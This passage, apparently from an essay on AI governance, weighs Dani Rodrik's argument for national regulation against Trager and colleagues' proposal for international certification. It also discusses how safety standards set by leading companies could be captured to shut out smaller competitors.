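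Rodrik's own principles allow for this reply, since preventing a worldwide catastrophe is a global public good. The disagreement is about how many AI dangers require global public goods to prevent them. As in his example of bank regulation, a government already has good reason to prevent an AI failure that would shut down its own country's hospitals. It has less reason to guard against an engineered virus that could do most of its damage abroad. Trager and colleagues think their scheme could also deal with problems such as algorithmic bias, but Rodrik's case for national rules is much stronger for those problems.

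His warning about capture applies even to dangers that need international rules. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could choose standards that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. A certification body could reduce this risk by publishing the evidence for each standard and consulting smaller developers and the public before adopting it.
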